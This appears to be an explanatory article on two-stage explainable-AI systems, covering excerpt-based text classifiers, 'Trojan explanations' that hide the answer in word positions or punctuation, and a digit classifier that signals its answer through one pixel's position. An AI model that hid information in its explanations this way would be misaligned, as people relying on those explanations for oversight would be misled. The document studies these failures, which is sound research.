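# What it guarantees to make an AI system's answer depend only on its explanation

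## What coupling an explanation to an answer means

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a system gave a particular answer. Many of its methods take a finished system and estimate which words or pixels mattered. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls these methods post-hoc and contrasts them with an intrinsic approach, in which designers constrain the architecture so that the computation itself produces the explanation.

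Coupled architectures take the intrinsic approach and have two stages. The explainer reads the full input and produces an explanation, such as a text excerpt, a set of scores for named concepts, a passage of reasoning, or a short program. The answerer reads only the explanation and produces the answer. When the explanation is an excerpt, researchers usually call the stages the selector and the predictor.

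Suppose a system sorts hospital letters by urgency in two stages. The first stage picks one sentence from a letter, and the second rates the letter's urgency from that sentence alone. Researchers call such systems "faithful by construction" because a nurse who is shown the sentence knows that no other sentence went into the second stage. The nurse still doesn't know why the first stage picked that sentence or how the second stage used it, though the term can easily suggest otherwise.

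### Three arrangements

An AI system can combine an answer with an explanation in three ways, only one of which gives a coupled architecture. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for natural language processing, sorts the systems that generate explanations by how the explanation and the answer depend on each other. Here X stands for the input, E for the explanation and Y for the answer.

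A system can answer first and explain afterwards. A predictor computes Y from X, and an explainer then writes E using both. The answer would be the same without the explainer, so, as Lyu and colleagues argue, nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects how the system reached the answer. Developers also tend to train these explainers on human-written explanations, which pushes them towards sounding right.

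A system can produce its explanation and answer together. In one version, a single model generates both as one stretch of text. Another version has two stages, but the second reads the input along with the explanation. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, write this version as I → R; IR → O, where I is the input, R is the rationale and O is the output. They point out that a causal path from the input to the answer stays open. The second stage may therefore use the explanation or ignore it completely.

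Finally, the explainer can produce E from X and the answerer can produce Y from E alone, which in the same notation is I → R; R → O. This is the only arrangement in which the input can affect the answer only through the explanation. Kunz and colleagues describe such pipelines as faithful by construction but worse in performance, which gives developers a motive to show the answerer the input as well.

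Generating an explanation before the answer does not make the answer depend only on the explanation. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), borrows the term "explain-then-predict" from Lyu and colleagues' survey. In the survey, the predictor reads only the explanation, but in Sun's equations the answer comes from both the input and the explanation, p(y | x, e). A system called "explain-then-predict" may therefore still use the input when it answers. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model also writes step-by-step text before its answer, but the model can normally still read the question while answering. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) therefore groups chain-of-thought with systems that answer from both the question and the explanation.

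### The guarantee and its conditions

The coupling guarantee is the statement that, with the explanation fixed, the rest of the input cannot change the answer. In probability notation, Y is independent of X given E:

p(y | x, e) = p(y | e), for every answer y and every pair x, e that can occur together.

This is equivalent to the Markov chain X → E → Y and to the equation I(X; Y | E) = 0, where I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. Someone who already has the explanation learns nothing more about the answer by reading the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the same equivalence to define a concept score that contains no information about the input beyond its concept.

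As a statement about probabilities alone, the formula is a little too easy to satisfy. If E is a complete copy of X, it holds for any system, including one whose answerer ignores E and reads X. A more useful version restricts what the answerer receives. The explainer computes E = g(X, V) and the answerer computes Y = f(E, U), where V and U are the random numbers that the two stages draw, as language models do when they sample words. If U is independent of the pair (X, V), the guarantee follows, because once the explanation is fixed at e, the answer is f(e, U), and its distribution doesn't depend on the input.

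For this to hold, E has to include everything that reaches the answerer. A bypass is any route by which information about the input reaches the answerer without passing through the explanation, and bypasses are easy to overlook in neural networks. For example, suppose a language model writes its reasoning and then answers with the question hidden. The internal activations it computed for each word of the reasoning depend on the question, so if the answering step reuses them, it still receives information about the question. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) closes this route by replacing the question with the reasoning text, so that the probability of each word of the answer depends only on that text and the answer's earlier words. In an image model, *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) identifies five internal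 paths by which one patch of a lung scan could reach the output of a single block of the network.

Positions and length can act as a bypass in the same way. Suppose the explainer picks three words from a letter. A screen shows them to the nurse as a list, while the answerer receives them in their original places with blanks in between. The answerer then also has the location of each word and the length of the letter. The guarantee holds for the words together with the blanks, and it fails for the list on the screen. (Even when reader and answerer see exactly the same thing, the form of an explanation can carry the answer, a problem that text classifiers show most clearly.)

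The answerer's random numbers must not depend on the input, and the answerer must not share the explainer's random numbers. Suppose the input is a single bit, 0 or 1. The explainer draws a random bit and reports "same" if the two match and "different" if they do not. The report alone carries no information about the input, since each word comes up half the time whichever bit went in. But an answerer with access to the same random bit can combine it with the report to recover the input exactly, even though the random bit itself does not depend on the input. Two stages that run from one shared random seed could in principle do this, so a careful implementation gives them separate seeds.

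### Direct and indirect effect

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to split the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through a third variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. In a coupled architecture, the explanation is the mediator. The direct effect of the input is the change in the answer when the input changes but the explanation stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in the answer that occurs because changing the input changes the explanation.

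The coupling guarantee makes the direct effect zero and leaves the indirect effect untouched. Since p(y | x) is the sum over all explanations of p(e | x) p(y | e), replacing the input x by x′ changes the probability of an answer by

Σₑ [p(e | x′) − p(e | x)] p(y | e).

The input appears only inside the bracket, in the explainer's term, so all of its influence on the answer, legitimate or not, passes through the explainer. If the explainer is an opaque neural network, the opacity has only moved to the step from input to explanation. Madsen and colleagues similarly complain that intrinsic designs in general often constrain one part of a network to be interpretable while the rest consists of ordinary black-box components.

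The indirect effect can be substantial even when the direct effect is exactly zero. Parveen and Zia built a model that hides patches of a CT scan behind a mask, and they proved that, for a fixed mask, the content of the hidden patches cannot alter the output. But the model computes the mask from the scan. In an earlier version of the model, they replaced the hidden patches with air on 213 validation images and let it recompute the mask. The new mask revealed every patch that had been hidden, and the raw scores for the medical concepts changed by 0.445 on average. These scores are log-odds, so a change of that size can move a probability from 50% to about 61%. Parveen and Zia therefore call their guarantee conditional on the mask.

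### How much an explanation can carry

Coupling also limits what an answer can reveal. Let S be any fact about the input, for example whether a letter comes from a returning patient. The data-processing inequality states that

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; E).

In words, the answer cannot carry more information about the fact than the explanation does. The proof is short. The information that E and Y jointly carry about S breaks up in two ways:

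I(S; E, Y) = I(S; E) + I(S; Y | E) = I(S; Y) + I(S; E | Y).

Under the coupling guarantee, I(S; Y | E) is zero, because S can affect the answer only through the input, and the input can affect it only through the explanation. Since I(S; E | Y) cannot be negative, the inequality I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; E) follows. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses the same steps to prove a conditional version, in which both sides are conditioned on some context the reader already has.

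The inequality is most useful when I(S; E) is zero. If the explanation contains no information about S, then neither does the answer, whatever the answerer computes. This is one possible basis for certifying that a decision did not draw on a protected attribute. Nonzero values need more careful interpretation, because mutual information is an average over inputs. A fact that is true of one input in a thousand has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so I(S; E) would look negligible even if the explanation disclosed the fact every time. A large I(S; E) does not prove misuse, since the answerer may not use that part of the explanation.

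Measured in the same units, the constraint is loose for written explanations. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token can carry up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so an explanation of 20 tokens can carry about 312 bits, while a yes-or-no answer needs one. Sensible English uses only a small part of that capacity, but a single free choice between "big" and "large" is still enough to transmit the whole answer. Excerpts also have spare capacity, even though the selector cannot invent words. There are roughly 5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 words out of 100, or about 69 bits.

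Limiting an explanation's length does not by itself force it to contain reasons. Viteri and colleagues cap the length of their model's reasoning, but they accept that in question answering, where the answer is shorter than the reasoning, the cap does not stop the model from storing the answer in its reasoning. For that case, they argue that a model cannot reliably solve a hard problem in the fixed amount of computation it spends reading the question, so it has to work through the problem in the reasoning text. This seems right for hard problems, but it does not apply to questions the model can answer at once, and there will be more of these questions as models improve.

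### Plausibility, faithfulness and what readers assume

The coupling guarantee is a claim about how information flows, but people usually want something else from an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

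An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. These highlights would help users, who could trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights. But none of the highlights would show what the model used to reach its answer.

For a coupled architecture as a whole, their definition becomes reasoning faithfulness, which means that the explanation, read as a person would read it, describes how the explainer and the answerer together reached the answer. The coupling guarantee does not imply this. Lyu and colleagues note that in an excerpt-based system only the excerpt enters the prediction, which does not establish how the predictor uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable"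 must be verified by the same tests as any post-hoc method.

It is less clear which tests those should be. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on assumptions, for example that a model gives similar answers to similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A test based on this assumption can show that an explanation method is unfaithful by finding a counterexample, but proving a method faithful would require checking a vast number of inputs. They expected strict faithfulness to remain unattainable and called for a graded measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical criterion: someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions than someone who has not. Coupling does not ensure that a system meets this criterion. The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters at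 least as much for today's language models. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge that these models' explanations of their own answers are often highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness, and warn that plausibility can mask a lack of faithfulness.

A system with a sound guarantee can still mislead people. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) attribute this to a gap between two things people do with an explanation. The first is causal attribution, which means identifying the chain of steps that led to the decision. Researchers had come to accept an excerpt as faithful if it was provably the only input to the predictor. This is the coupling guarantee under another name, and it does get the causal chain right. The second is social attribution, which means ascribing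 an intention to the steps, as when we say that somebody drank water because they were thirsty. People do this to machines as readily as to each other, and the architecture does not constrain it.

A reader who sees a highlighted sentence may naturally take it for a summary that the first stage made without first choosing an answer, and that the second stage then used to choose one. The reader may just as naturally take it for evidence selected to support an answer already chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a coupled system guarantees neither if both stages train on the final task, because the explainer could compute its own answer and select an excerpt that makes the second stage produce it.

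Readers can make the same mistake with labels. A neural module network answers a question by assembling small networks with names such as "count" and "compare", and the assembled program accurately records which networks ran. But developers typically train these modules only on final answers. Lyu and colleagues observe that the "compare" module could in theory produce the answer by itself while the output of "count" goes unused.

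A toy system, which sorts messages to a help desk, shows how little it takes:

1. Input: the message "I need this by Friday, thanks for your patience", with a note of whether the customer's account is paid or free.
2. Explainer: quote "I need this by Friday" if the account is paid, and "thanks for your patience" if it is free.
3. Answerer: read the quotation, and answer "urgent" if it names a day and "not urgent" if it does not.
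4. Result: the same message is urgent from a paid account and not urgent from a free one.

The answerer receives only the quotation, so the coupling guarantee holds exactly and the account type has no direct effect on the answer. The quotation is genuine, and the answer follows from it. If half the accounts are paid, the explanation carries one bit of information about the account type and so does the answer, as the data-processing inequality allows. Staff who see "I need this by Friday" next to "urgent" will reasonably conclude that the message was marked urgent because of the deadline. They will expect the same message from a free account to be marked urgent too, but it never is.

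## Text classifiers that see only an excerpt

The help-desk system is a toy version of a real design for classifying text that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola pioneered in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They called the excerpt that the selector passes to the predictor a rationale. Later researchers changed how the two parts learn, and some began to ask what a reader can infer from the excerpt.

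### How the selector learns

Lei and colleagues worked with beer reviews whose writers had also given star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Their system predicts one of these ratings in three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. It draws a yes or a no for each word, using those probabilities.
3. The predictor reads the words that drew a yes and predicts the rating.

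Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Instead, both networks learn to reduce a single cost:

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of breaks)

A break is a point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, so the last term is smaller for phrases than for scattered words. The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. A review of n words has 2ⁿ possible selections, too many to try, so the training procedure samples a few and shifts the selector's probabilities towards those with a low objective value.

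The excerpts looked good when checked against about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. Of the words the selector picked for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, against 80.6% for a simpler method based on attention weights. The selector's figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. But this test measures only plausibility, because it shows where the words came from and not how the predictor used them. When *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) tried the same method on a related beer task, the selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". These would have counted as correct in the earlier test, since most descriptions of a beer's appearance start with its colour, but they don't tell a reader whether the reviewer liked the beer.

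Yes-or-no draws also make training difficult, because a selector cannot adjust them in small steps. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, therefore let the selector give each word a number from 0 to 1. They start from a random variable that lies strictly between 0 and 1, stretch its range slightly past both ends, and then set everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. Many words get exactly 0 or 1, but ordinary gradient-based training still works. The predictor receives each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents the word) multiplied by the selector's number.

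A word with a score of 0.4 therefore reaches the predictor in a weakened form, though on-screen highlighting would just show it as selected. A word with a score of 0 leaves a blank, so positions and length can act as a bypass here too.

The phrase "faithful by construction" owes much of its currency to Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They found that both earlier systems tended to collapse during training and select either the whole text or nothing. Their own method, FRESH, avoids joint training:

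1. Train a support model on full documents, and use it to compute an importance score for every word.
2. Cut out either the highest-scoring run of words or the highest-scoring individual words.
3. Train a new predictor on these excerpts alone.

The importance scores can come from any method, including attention weights, which many researchers consider unreliable as explanations. Jain and colleagues can allow this because their guarantee covers only the last step, in which the final predictor reads the excerpt and nothing else.

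### What the design proves about unselected words

For excerpts, the coupling guarantee follows from masking the predictor's input. Let h be the selector's mask, with a 1 for each selected word of a document x and a 0 for every other word. The predictor receives h ⊙ x, the document with its unselected words blanked out. Suppose a document x′ differs from x only in unselected words, and the selector gives it the same mask. Then h ⊙ x′ = h ⊙ x, so the answer is the same, however complex the predictor is.

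*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this property "certification of exclusion" and describes it as a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor but not of the whole system, because editing an unselected word can change which words the selector picks.

The guarantee also requires the predictor to start from the excerpt's words. As Jain and colleagues point out, the vector that a modern language network computes for one word can carry information from every other word, so giving the selector's vectors to the predictor could let in information from outside the excerpt. FRESH avoids this because its predictor computes its own vectors from the excerpt alone. In question-answering tasks, FRESH selects only from the passage and leaves the question whole, so the guarantee is that the answer depends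 only on the excerpt and the question together.

One reason Jain and colleagues give for developing FRESH is the need to know whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. If the excerpt contains no gendered words, the predictor did not read any, but the selector read the full text and may have used gendered words there to choose the excerpt. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily explain why it selected a particular excerpt, and that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses it.

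### Trojan explanations

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for an excerpt that satisfies the guarantee but still misleads, because it carries information in a way the reader would not expect. They describe three kinds.

A selector can encode the answer in the positions of the words it selects. For example, it might highlight words near the start of a review when the review is positive and near the end when it is negative. A predictor that sees where words were left out can then infer the answer from the positions and ignore the words themselves.

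The selector can also signal the class through arbitrary tokens, for instance by sending commas for one class and full stops for another, or through the number of capital letters in the excerpt.

Finally, one class can serve as a default. Suppose a system sorts news into sport, business and world affairs. The selector sends sports words for sports stories, business words for business stories, and neutral words for world-affairs stories. The predictor answers "world affairs" whenever it sees neither sports words nor business words, so the highlight for a world-affairs story contains nothing about world affairs.

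To test whether real systems allow this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict each trained model's decision from its mask alone, without the words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, with a dash where training failed.

| Data set | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
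| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| 20News (newsgroup topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

On IMDB, someone who saw only which positions Lei and colleagues' selector had picked could guess the decision 69.1% of the time, compared with 54.2% for FRESH. FRESH scores closer to chance on most of the data sets where the two can be compared. This fits with a later proof that joint training can reward encoding.

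These numbers show that a signal is available, but not that the predictor uses it, as Jacovi and Goldberg themselves say. The classifier that found the signal is a different network, trained only to find it, and the original predictor may have learned to read the words instead. Masks can also reveal the answer when the selector is only picking out the relevant words. If unhappy customers tend to put their verdict in the last sentence and happy ones in the first, a selector that finds the verdict will produce masks that reveal the answer.

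Chance is also an easy baseline to beat. A mask is as long as its document, so it reveals the document's length, which may differ between classes. In Jain and colleagues' version of the Evidence Inference test set, the most common label makes up 39% of the cases. If FRESH's decisions follow roughly the same split, a classifier could match its 38.9% by always guessing that label.

In a second test, which has a better baseline, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the model's decision from counts of features such as commas, full stops, brackets and capital letters, first in the excerpt and then in the full text. For Lei and colleagues' model, excerpts gave 57.8% on IMDB, against 51.2% for full reviews, and 46.8% on AGNews, against 41.4% for full texts. For FRESH, the gains on these two data sets were below two percentage points. Selecting excerpts had therefore concentrated the punctuation signal,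 at least slightly, but this test too does not show whether any predictor relied on it.

To test whether the predictor uses the positions of the selected words, a researcher would have to intervene on the predictor. One could move the words to other positions among the blanks, keeping their order, and see whether the answer changes.

### Eight claims about a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg also list eight claims that someone might attach to highlighted words:

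1. The words support the decision.
2. The system chose the words after making the decision.
3. The words are enough for making the decision.
4. The system chose the words without regard to the decision.
5. The system chose the words before making the decision.
6. The words include all the information behind the decision.
7. The pattern of selection is enough for the predictor to decide.
8. The words explain nothing.

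Few readers would think of the last two, which describe the failures above. The first six are reasonable and spell out what readers assume when they treat a highlight as evidence or as a summary. Both readings include the claim that the words are enough.

Select-then-predict systems guarantee none of the six. If the system works as intended, it selects words before it produces an answer, so the selector cannot have picked them to support an existing answer. If the selector has instead reached its own answer, that answer shaped the choice of words and may rest on information the highlight leaves out, so the highlight is not a summary either.

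The claim that the selected words are enough is the hardest to dismiss, because the predictor used no other words to reach its answer. But it may also have relied on a pattern in how the selector chooses words. For example, if the selector sends the word "the" only when a review is positive, "the" is enough for this predictor but useless to anyone who doesn't know the pattern.

The argument applies to FRESH even though its parts are trained separately, because its support model learns the task from full documents and that model's scores determine what goes into the excerpt. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a selector could produce a true summary if it had no access to the final task, but they knew of no model with this property. In their own proposal, the predictor makes its decision from the full text before anything is selected.

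Researchers have tried to enforce some of the claims through training. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes one approach, which targets the claim that the selected words include all the information. The approach adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the leftover words, and trains the selector to make that network fail. If this works, the leftover words contain little useful evidence. But the predictor can still respond to the punctuation in the excerpt and ignore the evidence.

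### What excerpts cost in accuracy

Jain and colleagues compared the three systems with a model that reads the full text. The scores below are macro F1. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score, and macro F1 is its average over the classes. Each system's score is the better of its results with continuous and scattered excerpts.

| Data set | Share of text selected | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
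|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The losses range from almost nothing to severe. FRESH loses the most on SST, where documents average 17 words and a 20% excerpt has three or four. Its score there falls from 0.90 to 0.81. The distance from a perfect score therefore grows from 0.10 to 0.19, which Jacovi and Goldberg report as a 90% increase in error.

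These results may understate how well the older systems can perform. Jain and colleagues rebuilt them on BERT, a pretrained language network, and retrained only its top layers. They note that blanking out word vectors may hurt such networks when they are retrained this way. In their own experiments on a five-class version of SST, Bastings and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text, compared with 47.4% with all of it. Training was also unstable. Lei and colleagues' system scored between 0.47 and 0.84 on SST across runs that differed only in their random seeds.

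On long film reviews, where the loss was smallest, almost any excerpt was enough to classify the review. Jain and colleagues asked people to classify reviews from excerpts alone. The participants got 92% right with continuous excerpts from FRESH and 84% with continuous excerpts placed at random. On MultiRC, where the answer usually depends on particular sentences, people got 69% right from FRESH's excerpts, 65% from random ones and 87% from excerpts chosen by humans. High accuracy from an excerpt is therefore weak evidence that the selector chose well when a document repeats its message throughout.

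### Extractive rationales in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still state the guarantee much as researchers did a decade ago, though the evidence about encoding has changed. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), restricting the classifier to the rationale ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) likewise calls the selected features faithful by design, and focuses on making small models easier to train by letting them learn from a larger model's rationales.

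Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which predictors use meaningless patterns. In one example, which they say they cherry-picked, the selector's whole rationale for a positive review of a beer's appearance was a single full stop. They then trained a selector to pick a random 10% of each review, regardless of its label, and trained a predictor on these excerpts. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor that had learned from full reviews reached only about 58% on the same excerpts, so they contained little real opinion. The first predictor had learned accidental patterns, and it did much worse on new reviews. The experiment shows how readily a predictor learns such patterns, although memorising noise is not the same as sharing a code with the selector.

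In their other experiment, they trained an attacker to pick words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", for instance, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The attacks on standard systems succeeded at a high rate. This is stronger evidence than the mask-only test because it measures how the actual predictor responds. It isn't conclusive, since many reviews contain both praise and complaints, and the attacker may sometimes have picked a genuine opinion that supports the wrong label.

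Liu and colleagues also used the attacker to fix the problem, by training the predictor to treat the attacker's excerpts as uninformative. On hotel reviews rated for service, agreement between the selected words and those marked by humans rose from an F1 of 33.5 to 47.1 (out of 100), while accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%. The original system was therefore almost always right, even though it mostly selected words that people did not consider relevant.

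*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tests a different way to hide unselected values in tables, images and genetic data. If a system always replaces these values with zero, the predictor can use the zeros as a signal. *Hide&Seek* instead replaces them with random values drawn from the data, so that the predictor can't easily tell what is missing. In theory, this rules out leakage if the random values fit the selected ones perfectly. In practice, the method draws each value separately, which doesn't guarantee that fit, but Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments. Text would be harder, because a random word in the middle of a sentence usually stands out.

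The method mixes each original value with a random one in some proportion, so a value with a low importance score can still partly reach the predictor. Only a score of exactly zero excludes a value completely. The guarantee about unselected inputs is therefore weaker than in FRESH.

Researchers have also questioned the usual measures of a good excerpt. One common measure is sufficiency, meaning how little a model's prediction changes when it sees only the excerpt. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that sufficiency scores reflect the influence of the text outside the excerpt, and that good scores do not predict whether the excerpts help a classifier.

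Developers have a practical reason to keep using excerpts when documents are long. *MIL-BERT* (2026) applies a selector and a predictor to texts of any length and derives performance guarantees for idempotent selectors, which return their own excerpt unchanged when given it as input. Idempotence makes one of the eight claims easier to defend, because anyone can run the whole system on the excerpt alone and get the same answer. It does not prevent encoding, because a selector that reduces every positive review to a full stop, and returns a full stop when given one, is also idempotent.

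Some developers now train the selector on a different task from the predictor. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a selector that learns which sentences of a report are evidence for each of several named variables. The selector quotes those sentences word for word, and a separate classifier uses them to predict whether the death was an overdose. This is closer to the summarising selector that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, because the selector is trained to find evidence for each variable rather than to predict the final verdict. How close it comes depends on whether the verdict influenced the people or models that labelled the sentences. The developers also test a version in which the classifier reads the full report alongside the quotations. The quotations are still word for word, but the coupling guarantee no longer holds because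 the classifier can also use the rest of the report.

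## A digit classifier explained by a single pixel

With text, it is hard to prove that a selector is encoding the answer, because the words it picks are often real evidence too. Images of handwritten digits leave much less doubt. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a selector and a predictor together on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 such images. Each image has 784 pixels (28 × 28), and the selector could pass only one of them to the predictor. The predictor still named the digit correctly in 96.0% of the test images, almost as often as a network that saw every pixel (97.8%).

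No single pixel shows enough of a digit to tell a 3 from an 8. But the selector processes the whole image, so it can classify the digit and encode the answer in the position of the pixel it selects. The coupling guarantee still holds, because the predictor reads only that pixel and its position. A person who sees the pixel learns nothing about why the system classified the digit as a 3. This is the position-based Trojan explanation again, with almost no real evidence in it.

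### Why joint training rewards a code

The method in this experiment is called L2X and dates from 2018. Many older explanation methods test a large number of feature subsets for every input, which is slow. L2X and a similar method, INVASE, instead train one selector that picks features for any new input in a single pass. Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to maximise the average of

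log q_pred(y | m(x, s)) − λ R(s)

over the training examples and the selector's random draws. Here x is the input, y is the correct label, and s is the mask that the selector draws after reading x. The function m(x, s) blanks out the unselected features, and q_pred is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets its weight. INVASE uses this form, while L2X drops the penalty and fixes the maximum number of features in advance.

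The objective rewards the pair for getting the label right, regardless of how the predictor does it. A mask that encodes the label gets as much reward as one that shows good evidence, and it can be much smaller, which keeps the penalty low.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this can make a code the best possible solution. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that every extra feature raises the penalty. The selector decides on each feature separately, and the blank is a value that no real feature can take, so the predictor's input always shows which features the selector picked. Under these conditions, the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input.

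For digits, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Assign a different pixel to each of the ten digits. With 784 pixels there are plenty to choose from.
2. Let the selector work out the digit, which is possible because the image determines it, and pick the assigned pixel.
3. Let the predictor look up the position and give that digit a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, the highest value the first term can reach.
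4. Picking two or more pixels cannot improve on 0 and costs a larger penalty, so any solution that does so scores lower.

The code doesn't always need even one pixel, since an empty selection can stand for one of the digits. A jointly trained system that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison did something close to this, using a few pixels or none to signal 1s and 7s.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training may not reach. INVASE seemed to optimise poorly on the digits and picked much the same pixels whichever digit it saw. Uncertain labels don't remove the incentive, because the selector can also encode probabilities. Each mask then works like a row number in a table of probabilities that the predictor has memorised. There are 307,721 masks that show at most two of the 784 pixels, so masks this small can point to that many different rows.

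### Features that decide which other features matter

Joint training can also produce explanations that contain real evidence but omit something important. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with eleven independent random variables. When x₁₁ is zero or more, the label depends on x₁ to x₈. When x₁₁ is negative, it depends on x₄ to x₁₀. They call x₁₁ a control-flow feature because it only determines which of the other variables matter. It matters for every input, so a good explanation would include it.

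A jointly trained selector scores better by leaving out x₁₁. It can select x₁ to x₈ in one case and x₄ to x₁₀ in the other, so the predictor can infer which case applies from the selected set. The predictions are as good as if the predictor had received x₁₁, and the penalty counts one fewer feature. Lemma 2 extends this to any label generated by a decision tree, as long as each leaf uses a different set of features. If two leaves used the same set, the selection would not show which leaf applies.

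Their hypothetical medical example concerns a system that predicts death among patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, a heart scan shows how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained selector would show the scan or the X-ray and leave out the troponin result. Because the image is relevant, a clinician would have no reason to be suspicious and might conclude that the blood test did not affect the prediction.

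Better optimisation would not solve this. The objective is intended to keep predictions from the selected features close to predictions from the full input. Ellinson and colleagues, who study a broader class of such variables called "switch features", show that the selections that score best on the objective are not the ones that keep these predictions closest.

### Training on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues propose to stop the predictor from learning the selector's code. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate network called the evaluator. Each pixel in a training image is kept or blanked out by a coin flip, and the evaluator learns to predict the label from what is left. The coin flips don't depend on the image, so the mask contains no information about the label. An ideal evaluator therefore gives each label its true probability given only the values of the visible pixels. To test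 a selector, a researcher gives its selections to the evaluator and checks how far accuracy falls.

Two tests that are more obvious don't work as well. One is to give the selected pixels to a classifier trained on complete images, but that classifier may behave unpredictably when most of an image is blank. The other is to retrain the classifier on the selector's own output. This avoids the first problem, but the new classifier can learn the code too.

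REAL-X applies the same idea to training. Its predictor learns only from random subsets of the features, while its selector learns to pick a few features that lead this predictor to the correct label. Giving a pixel's position a private meaning is useless because the predictor never learns that meaning. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains the two parts jointly. The table shows accuracy on the digits in per cent.

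| System | With its own predictor | With the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's score drops to about what you would get by always guessing the most common digit. Joint training seems to cause most of the drop, since REAL-X and BASE-X are otherwise very similar but score 30 percentage points apart. REAL-X also loses seven points, perhaps because its selector has adapted to quirks of its own predictor that the evaluator doesn't share.

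The exact figure for L2X may be unreliable because the evaluator was not trained on single-pixel images. Coin flips leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible and practically never leave just one. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure, since the brightness of one pixel could not identify ten digits with 96% accuracy.

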